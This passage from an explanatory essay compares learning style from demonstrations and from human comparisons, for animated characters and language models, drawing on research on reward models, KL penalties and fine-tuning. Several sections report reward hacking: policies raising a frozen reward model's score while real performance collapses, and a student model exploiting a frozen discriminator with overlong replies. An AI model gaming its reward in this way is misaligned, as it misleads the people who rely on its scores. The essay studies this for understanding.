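These results compare equal numbers of labels, but some kinds of label can take much more work than others. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Recording 10,000 demonstrations, each starting from a different situation, would be a huge project. All the feedback here came from programs. The demonstrator was a trained policy with the same body as the learner, so its demonstrations needed no studio or retargeting and were never clumsy. Metz and colleagues admit that descriptions would be hard to collect from people. They also measured success by each task's reward,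 so the results don't show which kind of feedback best conveys a style.

The set-up may also have put comparisons at a disadvantage, because the researchers collected all the feedback before training the policy. The Pong experiment showed that comparisons work better when people can judge new behaviour as it appears.

### When a standard is simpler than the behaviour

A few hundred comparisons can be enough to train a policy to do a backflip, even though they contain too little information to specify every action. People only have to convey what counts as a good result, and the policy works out the actions through practice. Checking a result is often simpler than producing it, a difference that computer scientists call the generation–verification gap.

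*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap to explain a puzzle about language models. A developer can train a policy directly on people's comparisons, or first train a reward model on them and then train the policy against that model. The paper proves that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. In practice, the second route usually works better, even though the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from.

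They tested this on summarisation models, using the same comparisons, starting model and training procedure for both routes. For the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. GPT-4o then preferred the resulting model's summaries to the alternative about 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

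Their explanation is that a network can learn a simple standard from fewer examples than a complicated behaviour. In a maze, for instance, a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall. A few examples may be enough to learn this standard, but a policy has to turn the right way at every point. With a reward model, the policy only has to search among behaviours that are good by some fairly simple standard.

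If this is right, the advantage should disappear when checking an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases. For summaries of only two words, the longer route improved the result by about one percentage point at most. In the other case, it brought no improvement. The score there counted how many words a summary shared, in the same order, with one a person had written. To check a summary, the reward model would have to predict the person's version, and a policy that could predict it could output it.

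Reward models much smaller than the policy were also about as good as larger ones at picking the best summary, which suggests the standard really was simpler. The researchers found evidence against several other explanations but couldn't rule out that they contribute. Most of the evidence comes from one kind of task, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Both routes in these experiments used comparisons, so the results don't show that human judgments work better than demonstrations. The same argument has long been a reason to learn a reward from demonstrations instead of cloning the demonstrator's actions. It also applies to AMP, whose policy finds the right forces through practice. The gap reduces the number of labels needed for either method. Comparisons in particular benefit from a different gap, between what people can recognise and what they can perform.

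### When judging costs less

Judging clearly takes less human input than demonstrating when nobody can perform the behaviour, or when the performer's body is so different from the learner's that retargeting would lose what matters. It probably also takes less when the standard is simple, a short clip is enough to judge it, and the policy soon produces attempts that differ visibly in quality. Hopper's backflip met all these conditions.

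Demonstrations take less human effort than judgments when a suitable recording already exists, even if few people could have performed what it shows. They probably also take less when the standard consists of many particular details. If a character has to move like a particular dancer, the judge needs to know how that dancer moves, and the reward model has to learn it from the judge's choices, one at a time. Similarly, when summaries had to match a particular person's wording, checking them was no simpler than writing them.

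The amount of human input also depends on how long the behaviour lasts. Watching two performances of a three-minute dance back to back takes six minutes, so 900 comparisons would take 90 hours, but a dancer who knows the dance can record it in three minutes. Judges could compare two-second clips instead, but then they couldn't tell whether the dance works as a whole.

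## What happens when examples and judgments are combined?

A developer can use both examples and judgments, because a collection of examples shows what is typical and judgments show what is better.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the walking in a set of recordings is ordinary, 25 per cent is limping and 5 per cent is unusually graceful. People have compared the three gaits, and a reward model fitted to their answers gives limping a reward of 0, ordinary walking 1 and graceful walking 2. A policy that only imitates the recordings will at best reproduce the mixture, so it will limp a quarter of the time. If the policy only maximises the reward, it will always walk gracefully. This is better here only because the reward is right and the policy managed to discover graceful walking.

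### Between imitating and maximising

A KL penalty gives a policy in between. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the recordings)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Write p for a gait's share of the policy's walking and p_ref for its share of the recordings. The divergence is the sum of p log(p/p_ref) over the gaits. At the best mixture, nothing can be gained by moving a little of the policy's time from one gait to another, which means that r − β log(p/p_ref) must be the same for all of them. Solving for p gives

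p proportional to p_ref × exp(r/β)

With β = 1, the three gaits get 0.70 × 2.72 = 1.90, 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.37. Dividing by the total turns these into percentages:

| Policy | Ordinary | Limping | Graceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| β = 1 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| β = 0.5 | 63% | 3% | 33% |
| β = 0.25 | 20% | 0.1% | 79% |
| Pure maximisation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

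In the recordings, ordinary walking is 14 times as common as graceful walking. The reward for graceful walking is higher by 1, which multiplies its odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.25.

Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s, and researchers who tune language models later rediscovered much of this work. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a way of updating a belief. The starting model is the belief before any evidence, and exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from an automatic check.

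### A rare fault with a high score

We can add a fourth gait to the example, in which the figure glides across the floor. It appears in the 0.1 per cent of recordings where the cameras lost track of the feet. Nobody has compared this gait with the others, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5.

The policy glides about 6 per cent of the time with β = 1, 73 per cent of the time with β = 0.5, and almost always with β = 0.25. If gliding is really worth 0, the average real reward rises from 0.80 for pure imitation to 0.99 at β = 1, then falls to 0.35 at β = 0.5 and almost to 0 at β = 0.25. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall.

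No value of β solves the problem. Graceful walking never makes up more than about 16 per cent of the mixture, because any penalty weak enough to favour it also lets the fault dominate. But either kind of human input could solve the problem. A few comparisons that include gliding would correct the reward. Deleting the faulty clips would make the wrong reward harmless, because the policy gives no probability to a gait that is absent from the recordings.

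Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the general case, in which the reward model makes errors of every size. Whether a penalty works then depends on how rare the large errors are. Moving the policy to an output that has probability q under the starting model incurs a penalty of about β log(1/q). If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of size r has a probability of roughly exp(−r²/2), so the penalty for reaching it is about βr²/2, which for large errors exceeds the r added to the reward. If the probability falls only as 1/r², the penalty is about 2β log r, and a large enough error adds more reward than the penalty removes, however large β is. Kwa and colleagues showed that in such cases a policy can get arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to have errors of the safer kind,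 though they warn that future ones may not.

### A style that no example contains

If the recordings contain no graceful walking, its share is 0 × exp(2/β), which is 0 for every β. Judgments can change how often the policy uses a gait from the recordings, but they can't add a new gait.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that if the starting model gives every action some probability, so does the trained one. This guarantee is weak because that probability can be very small. Limping never disappears in the example, but with β = 0.25 it happens on only one step in 750. That is desirable for limping, but the same could happen to a perfectly good gait with a slightly lower reward.

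A stronger penalty does preserve variety, but the model can end up solving far fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares the penalty with rehearsing good solutions found during training, using a small language model. In one task, the strongest penalty kept answers far more varied than rehearsal did (0.93 against 0.56 on a diversity scale), and the model solved slightly more problems in eight tries. In a mathematics task, the model solved only 21 per cent of the problems with the same penalty, compared with 82 per cent with rehearsal. Staying close to the starting model was useful in the first task because that model's answers were already varied.

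Real policies are less restricted than the formula implies. A network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, and it can combine recorded parts in new ways, as the AMP character did when it walked and waved. But if a policy walks gracefully only once in a million attempts, a judge is unlikely to see it. Sometimes it makes sense to have the policy follow the recordings less closely, as *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* recommends for highly dynamic movements.

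### One demonstration, then questions

In the three-gait example, the examples come first and the judgments adjust them. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) tried the same order on a robot arm in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. Their method, DemPref, assumes that the designer already knows which measurements matter. For an arm reaching towards a target, these were its height above the table and its distances from the target and an obstacle. The reward is a weighted sum of the measurements, so the program only has to learn the weights.

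At first it treats all sets of weights as equally plausible. After a demonstration, it multiplies the plausibility of each set by

exp(t × reward of the demonstration under those weights)

where t is a small number that reflects how far to trust the demonstrator. This is a rough rule, because it ignores how much reward other movements would earn under the same weights. The person then compares pairs of movements. Each answer multiplies the plausibility of a set of weights by the probability that someone with those weights would have given it.

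Palan and colleagues first tested DemPref on simulated people whose weights they knew. With one demonstration and 10 questions, DemPref learned the weights as well as a method without a demonstration did with 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in the arm task. One demonstration therefore replaced roughly 10 to 25 questions.

More demonstrations didn't always help. With three instead of one, the program learned faster in the spacecraft task and, at first, in the driving task, but more slowly in the arm task. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and several mediocre ones made the program confident about the wrong weights.

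They also tried keeping the demonstration as one of the options in each question. Whenever the person preferred one of the robot's new movements, that movement replaced the demonstration. This helped most when the demonstration was poor, presumably because the robot could easily find something better.

Then 15 people trained a real robot arm in two ways. In one they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard, and in the other they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that both methods would do about equally well with a simulated person. Participants thought the arm trained with questions did the task better and preferred that method for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

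Many of them had found the arm hard to steer, which fits the idea that people judge better than they perform. But the arm trained on demonstrations alone had also often learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, which had little to do with clumsy steering. When the obstacle stood closer to it in the test, it sometimes didn't reach for the target at all. The five demonstrations all came from one arrangement of the table and didn't show how to balance reaching the target against avoiding the obstacle.

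Participants didn't find the combined method any easier, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question. The study shows that adding questions to demonstrations helps. It had no group that only answered questions, so the evidence that demonstrations improve on questions alone comes from simulated people.

### Why the demonstration should come first

The program in that study looked for questions whose answer it couldn't predict. In a longer paper from the same group, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues found a flaw in this rule. If the two movements are identical, nobody can predict which one the person will choose, so the rule treats the pair as a perfect question. Nearly identical movements have the same problem, because a person can't say whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

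Bıyık and colleagues therefore scored each question by

(program's uncertainty about the answer) − (person's own uncertainty when answering)

A pair of identical movements now scores zero. The best questions are those whose answers the program can't predict but the person can give at once. Human participants found these questions easier in all three tasks, and they preferred the resulting behaviour in the two tasks where the researchers checked.

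The paper also proves that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterwards. A given set of questions and a demonstration provide the same total information in either order. But a program that already has the demonstration can use it to choose its questions, and can always fall back on the ones it would have asked anyway. For example, if the demonstration shows that the person wants the arm low, the program needn't ask about that.

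This holds for a single question, but it is less certain for a series, because the program picks the best next question each time without planning ahead. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this approach isn't guaranteed to work well over a whole series. The theorem also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration at any point, but someone who has just watched the robot get 15 things wrong might demonstrate exactly what it's missing.

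In simulations of four tasks, with 100 runs each, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more, especially when there were few questions. Putting it first is still worthwhile because it requires nothing extra.

### Video games that random play can't start

DemPref learns a few weights on hand-chosen measurements. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, combined demonstrations and comparisons without such measurements, in nine video games. For each game, a policy first learned to copy an expert who had played a few rounds. Judges then compared clips of the policy's play, and a reward model learned from their answers. The policy continued training with the learned reward while the judges compared new clips. Throughout training, a separate term in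 the policy's loss favoured the expert's actions in the situations the expert had met.

In most of the experiments the judge was a program that compared game scores. It gave up to 6,800 answers per game.

Demonstrations helped most in games where pressing random buttons gets a beginner nowhere. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because none of the clips showed anything worth preferring. This is a practical instance of the problem of a style that no example contains, and the expert's play supplied the missing behaviour. In Qbert, a policy trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single round of play, was enough for a clear improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them.

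Comparisons also helped. With only about 1,000 of them, the policies beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Pong and Enduro, they played better than people can, which a perfect copy of the expert could not do.

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given standard. They seem to have measured this time by the number of comparisons, which leaves out the time the expert spent playing.

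There were exceptions, where adding one kind of data to the other made results worse. In Enduro, the expert was a fairly poor player, and adding demonstrations hurt performance. In Private Eye, which is hard to learn even from the real score, adding comparisons to imitation made the policy much worse.

One remedy for Private Eye was to turn the demonstrations into extra comparisons. The program paired clips of the expert with early clips of the policy and recorded the expert's as better, without asking anyone. This also helped in two other games that require a lot of exploration. But it hurt in Breakout, where the best players send the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall of bricks. The expert had never done this, and the automatic comparisons made the expert's play the standard.

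Human judges did worse than the program in three games and better in one. They tended to prefer clips in which the player seemed to be heading somewhere promising, hoping to encourage this. The policy then sometimes got stuck repeating a pointless movement they had approved. Demonstrations were a more reliable way to show the policy where to go.

The combination also did not remove the need for people to keep judging. When the researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it, the policy raised the predicted reward in three games while its real score collapsed. They saw lasting failures of this kind only with frozen reward models.

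### Fixing part of a movement

When a robot does a task nearly right, it can be easier for a person to take hold of its arm and change the part that is wrong than to demonstrate the whole task again or choose between two flawed attempts. The correction is partly a judgment, since it shows that the original was worse, and partly a demonstration, since it shows what to do instead. It can therefore introduce behaviour the robot has never tried.

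Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, found a simple way to learn from all three kinds of input by turning them into comparisons. For a demonstration, the program makes many slightly bent copies of the person's path and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model to score the original path above each copy. For a correction, the model learns to score the corrected section above both its bent copies and the robot's original section. Rankings of whole attempts are already comparisons.

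Making the bent copies takes no human time, but using them assumes that every detail of the demonstrated path is better than small changes to it. If the person's hand shook, the reward model may learn to reward the shaking.

In one test, simulated people used six interactions to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee, either close to the table or without passing over a laptop. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings gave better results than six interactions of one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections were the most useful single kind, probably because each one responded to what the robot had just learned, while the demonstrations all came at the start.

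Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, again with six interactions. The mixed method came closer to the intended movement than adversarial imitation and the Atari method in all three tasks, but it was clearly better than behavioural cloning in only one. Six interactions is very few for the Atari method, which normally uses thousands of comparisons. Participants thought the mixed method had learned best, but they did not find it significantly easier to use and showed no clear preference for giving several kinds of feedback.

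The advantage also depends on what the designer can specify beforehand. Mehta and Losey compared their method with two older ones that, like DemPref, learn weights on a set of measurements. When the robot had all the relevant measurements, their method did no better than the others, and in some tasks worse. When a relevant measurement was missing, such as the angle of the cup, their method usually did better. One of the older methods could fit the corrections using only the measurements it had, while the other used extra demonstrations to try to learn the missing one. A designer specifying measurements for a tacit standard is very likely to leave out a relevant one.

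### One policy with adjustable style

AMP already combines recordings with a second source of reward, the task reward, so a reward model trained on comparisons could take that place or join it. A recent method called PrefAMP sounds as if it does this, but its "preferences" are not human comparisons. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, use the word for a set of weights on five written style terms:

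- energy use, where less is better
- arm swing, measured by how fast the shoulders turn
- the height of the foot as it swings forward
- the sideways distance between the feet
- smoothness, measured by how little the action changes from one step to the next

The five weights add up to 1. For each attempt in training, the program draws new weights at random and gives them to the policy as an input. A user can then change the weights of the finished policy, for example to get more arm swing, without training it again. In MimicKit, the software package by Peng mentioned earlier, the reward at each step is

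0.19 × (task reward) + 0.19 × (AMP style reward) + 0.63 × (weighted sum of the five terms)

The recordings supply the general look of human movement, and the written terms shift it in directions that the user can name. The recordings are needed because a term like arm swing doesn't specify how much swing is enough, and only rises with the speed of the shoulders up to a limit.

Huang and colleagues asked at which point in training the program should combine the separate rewards. Reinforcement learning estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward the action led to than is usual in that situation. The program can add up the rewards first and estimate a single advantage, or estimate an advantage for each reward and add those up. It can also limit how far each advantage may change the policy in one update, and combine them only after that. A fourth method, PCGrad, finds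 rewards that would change the policy in opposite directions and removes the conflicting part of each change.

To test the results, they raised one weight at a time from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured all five styles. A good policy changes the chosen style a lot and the others little. These are the average changes per unit of weight, with each style measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Software and point of combination | Change in the chosen style | Change in the other styles | Task score |
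|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions: rewards | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| ProtoMotions: advantages | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| ProtoMotions: limited updates | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| ProtoMotions: PCGrad | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| MimicKit: rewards | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| MimicKit: advantages | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| MimicKit: limited updates | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

In ProtoMotions, another software package, adding the rewards together first produced a policy that responded about twice as strongly and did the task much better, but the change also affected the other styles more. With the methods that combine later, the smoothness weight had almost no effect. In MimicKit the differences were small, and those methods did slightly better overall. The only result that appeared in both packages was that combining later affected the other styles less.

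The size of the gap in ProtoMotions is surprising because, with perfect estimates, the advantage of a sum of rewards equals the sum of their advantages, so the first two methods should produce the same policy. The gap must come from errors in the estimates or from details such as scaling, which may differ between packages. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause. Some spillover is also unavoidable, since a robot can't lift its feet higher without using more energy.

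No people judged these movements, so the results show how well a policy follows written weights, not whether it looks better. Human judgments could help choose the weights. Few people could say that they want 0.3 for arm swing and 0.1 for step width, but people could compare two walks, and DemPref learns this kind of weight from such comparisons. Huang and colleagues didn't try this. The comparisons could still only adjust the weights on the five qualities already chosen for measurement.

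## Do the same lessons hold for the style of language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Like a character's controller, it is a policy. The situation is the user's request plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A finished text therefore records every action its writer took, whereas a motion-capture clip records the movement but not the forces that produced it. A text example also does not have to be adapted to a body, as a clip does.

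Behavioural cloning, which suits bodies badly, is thus the usual way to train on written examples. Researchers call it supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and train it further on texts of the kind they want. The loss for each example is

−log p₁ − log p₂ − log p₃ − …

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that the writer actually chose. On average this loss is smallest when the model chooses every token as often as the writers did. If one in ten of the example replies opens with flattery, about one in ten of the model's replies will too, just as AMP's character learned to limp as often as the actors.

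Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the comparison method to a model's replies, usually with a KL penalty. In an early success, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained the models further on comparisons. People preferred the resulting summaries to the users' own, whereas a perfect imitator of the users would have won only half the time.

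### Longer answers and familiar words

Comparisons also change the style of the writing in ways that nobody asked for. The best-known example is length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 paper on the biases of reward models, connects such biases to the comparisons used in training. It describes how a reward model can come to rely on a feature that differs between the preferred and rejected replies, and how further training then magnifies a small imbalance. A reward model learned from whole clips that stumbling was bad through the same kind of inference. If the preferred replies tend to be longer or to contain more lists, the reward model can't easily distinguish a preference for length from a preference for something that came with it.

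The researchers added comparisons in which the reply with the suspect feature was marked as worse. This reduced the bias, but much of it remained.

Automatic judges have a similar weakness. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that language models used as judges tended to favour longer answers in creative writing, and agreed with people less often when people preferred the shorter answer. Those models are older, but the finding is a reason for caution about any study that uses a language model to pick the better text.

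A preference for familiar wording is harder to notice. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and can process easily. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people comparing texts therefore favour typical ones, and that this is a major reason why trained models keep telling the same joke. They model a person's judgment as

reward = real quality + α × log(probability of the text under a base model)

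If people don't care how typical a text is, α is 0. To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical reply tended to be rated as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07.

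I would hesitate to call all of this bias.

Two replies can be equally correct while one is much clearer. Clear writing is probably also more predictable, so part of α may reflect real quality.

The effect on variety follows from the formula for a policy trained with a KL penalty, in which a text's share is proportional to p_ref × exp(r/β). With the extra term in the reward, it becomes

p proportional to p_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(real quality/β)

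Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If α is twice β, the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent. If α is four times β, they become 92, 7 and 1 per cent. The jokes are still equally good, but the commonest has crowded out the others. (The measured values of α can't go straight into this formula, because they apply to the average probability per token and the formula needs the probability of the whole text. They show the direction of the effect better than its size.)

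The KL penalty already favours typical text, and the judges seem to reward it too. AMP's discriminator, by contrast, lowers the reward for a movement that the policy overuses.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's output less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After preference optimisation, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. This is a slightly odd test of variety, because a truthful model ought to give the same answer each time. The paper's own finding is more convincing evidence that models lack variety. They have favourite names for fictional characters, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from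 Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) instead attributes the loss to training to follow instructions more generally, and Zhang and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on examples can also narrow a model's output.

At least some of the lost variety can be recovered. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and raised people's ratings by 25.7 per cent. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety without any retraining, so the model could still produce the other jokes, though they had become improbable.

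### Training on an author's books

The best evidence for learning from examples comes from a study of literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) chose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of each author. Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed outline of the passage.

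GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They left the passages that the writers had to emulate out of the training.

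Readers saw one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which. For quality, they chose the better written one. For style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the one that captured the voice better. The 28 writers served as expert readers, though never of their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. These are the odds ratios, where a number above 1 favours the AI, with the share of choices that went to the AI:

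| Readers | AI passage | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| Experts | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Prompted | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| General readers | Fine-tuned | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the shares. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that experts chose the AI passage 74 per cent of the time, or about 2.8 times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The ratio is about 8 because it divides the odds of an AI passage being chosen, 2.8, by the odds of a human passage being chosen, 1/2.8. The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned models, and the others are calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

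Even so, the reversal among experts is large. It is beyond reasonable doubt for style but less certain for quality. The confidence interval for the experts' odds ratio on quality runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI between 52 and 63 per cent of the time.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts disliked. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that Pangram scored as more AI-like, and the density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

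The prompted models also had 20 examples and a written description of the style, but these weren't enough. Demonstrations should be the most efficient way to convey a standard like an author's voice, which consists of many particular details. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81. More text by an author didn't measurably improve the imitation within the range the researchers had.

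The study doesn't directly compare learning from examples with learning from judgments, because nobody trained a model on comparisons of Rushdie imitations. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage, since they learned from the complete works while the human writers saw 20 excerpts (although some had presumably read the books). Because the writers were imitating someone else, the results don't show that readers would prefer the AI to Rushdie, or to these writers working in their own voices. The study used only one fine-tuned passage per author, and 450 words is too short to test a plot.

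Readers also agreed much less than judges of movement did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. With two passages to choose from, 0.08 means two general readers picked the same one roughly 55 per cent of the time. Any two judges of generated movement agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and they usually had four clips to choose from.

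As a group, the general readers clearly preferred the AI's writing, so they weren't choosing at random. But a reward model trained on their answers would learn a weak average taste that differs from the experts'. When developers collect comparisons of prose, the choice of judges may matter more than the number of answers.

### A discriminator for text

Like all cloning, fine-tuning on examples never trains the model to continue from its own mistakes. The nearest counterpart of AMP for text is generative adversarial distillation. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. They could collect its replies but not its token probabilities.

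The training data has one reply by the teacher for each of 200,000 prompts. The student writes its own reply to the prompt, and a discriminator gives each of the two replies a single score, D. The discriminator trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, as if a judge had always preferred the teacher's reply. The student then trains by reinforcement learning with D as its reward, and the discriminator keeps training alongside it.

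A short calculation shows what this reward measures. Let p(y) be the probability that the teacher writes reply y, and q(y) the probability that the student does. If one of two replies, a and b, came from each model, the probability that a is the teacher's is

p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a))

The Bradley–Terry formula gives this probability when D(y) equals log(p(y)/q(y)) plus a constant. So D again measures relative frequency, not quality, even though the loss comes from the study of preferences.

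The average of log(p/q) over the student's replies is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher. It falls steeply if the student writes things the teacher never would, but only a little if the student leaves things out. Omitting a tenth of the teacher's repertoire lowers the average by 0.11, and omitting half lowers it by 0.69. Cloning has the opposite tendency, because its loss becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher wrote.

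Chi and colleagues saw this difference in a toy experiment with a student too simple to reproduce everything the teacher did. When trained by cloning, the student spread its probability over all possible outputs, whereas adversarial training made it concentrate on some of the teacher's common outputs. They consider this an advantage for a small model, but it is mode collapse again, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the full range of a style.

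On real prompts, the adversarial method did better than cloning. GPT-4o scored the replies of a student model, Qwen2.5-14B, at 50.0 before training, 50.6 after cloning and 52.1 after adversarial training. The teacher scored 51.7. On Dolly, a set of prompts unlike the training prompts, cloning lowered the student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while adversarial training raised it to 50.4. In almost every comparison, human judges preferred the adversarial student in more than half of cases and the alternative in less than 30 per cent. The cloned student shared more short phrases with the teacher, so it had apparently copied wording at the expense of something more general.

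Several lessons from simulated characters also held for language models. When the researchers froze the discriminator and trained the student against it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when they kept updating the discriminator. Even then, they chose the best saved version of each student from those whose replies were an acceptable length, which suggests that length still needed monitoring. They also had to train the student to copy the teacher before starting adversarial training. Without this step, the discriminator could probably tell the two models apart too easily to be useful, and a smaller student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7.

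A follow-up, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), confirms that the reward depends on which of the student's replies the discriminator trains on. It makes the reward steadier by keeping comparisons in use for longer, as AMP's replay buffer does with old transitions. *SODA* (2026) looks for a compromise between cloning and full adversarial training, and notes that plain cloning is still the usual choice because it is simple and stable.

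The examples in these experiments came from another language model, which can answer any prompt 200,000 times, as no novelist would. The descriptions that Chakrabarty and colleagues generated for each excerpt could serve as prompts for an adversarial version of their study, but Chi and colleagues didn't test human writing.

### Experts who disagree about research

Literary readers may disagree because taste is personal, but researchers judging a plan for an experiment also disagree, even though they have more of a common purpose. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this disagreement in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements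 in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals they preferred 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68 per cent for preferences held with strong confidence, though this figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence. The combination does seem to matter, because agreement across all preferences was 49 per cent after discussion, slightly lower than before.

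They also classified the reasons the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, in 6 per cent both found it confusing, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably settle most of those. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalise, which perhaps only running the experiment could settle. A further 21 per cent came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, and more careful reading won't settle those.

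For the finished test, the researchers kept pairs where an expert was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another expert would agree 77 per cent of the time. A more conventional measure gives 83 per cent but covers only 50 of the pairs. Filtering makes the standard cleaner by dropping the close calls, where research judgment may matter most.

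Language models did poorly even on these clearer cases. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts 60 per cent of the time, and most others were near chance. This was partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When they weren't shown the question, they did 17 percentage points better on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. General ability didn't seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

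Giving the models examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. Their explanations suggest that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. As with the zombie's slow walk, a feature that happened to be in the examples took the place of the standard.

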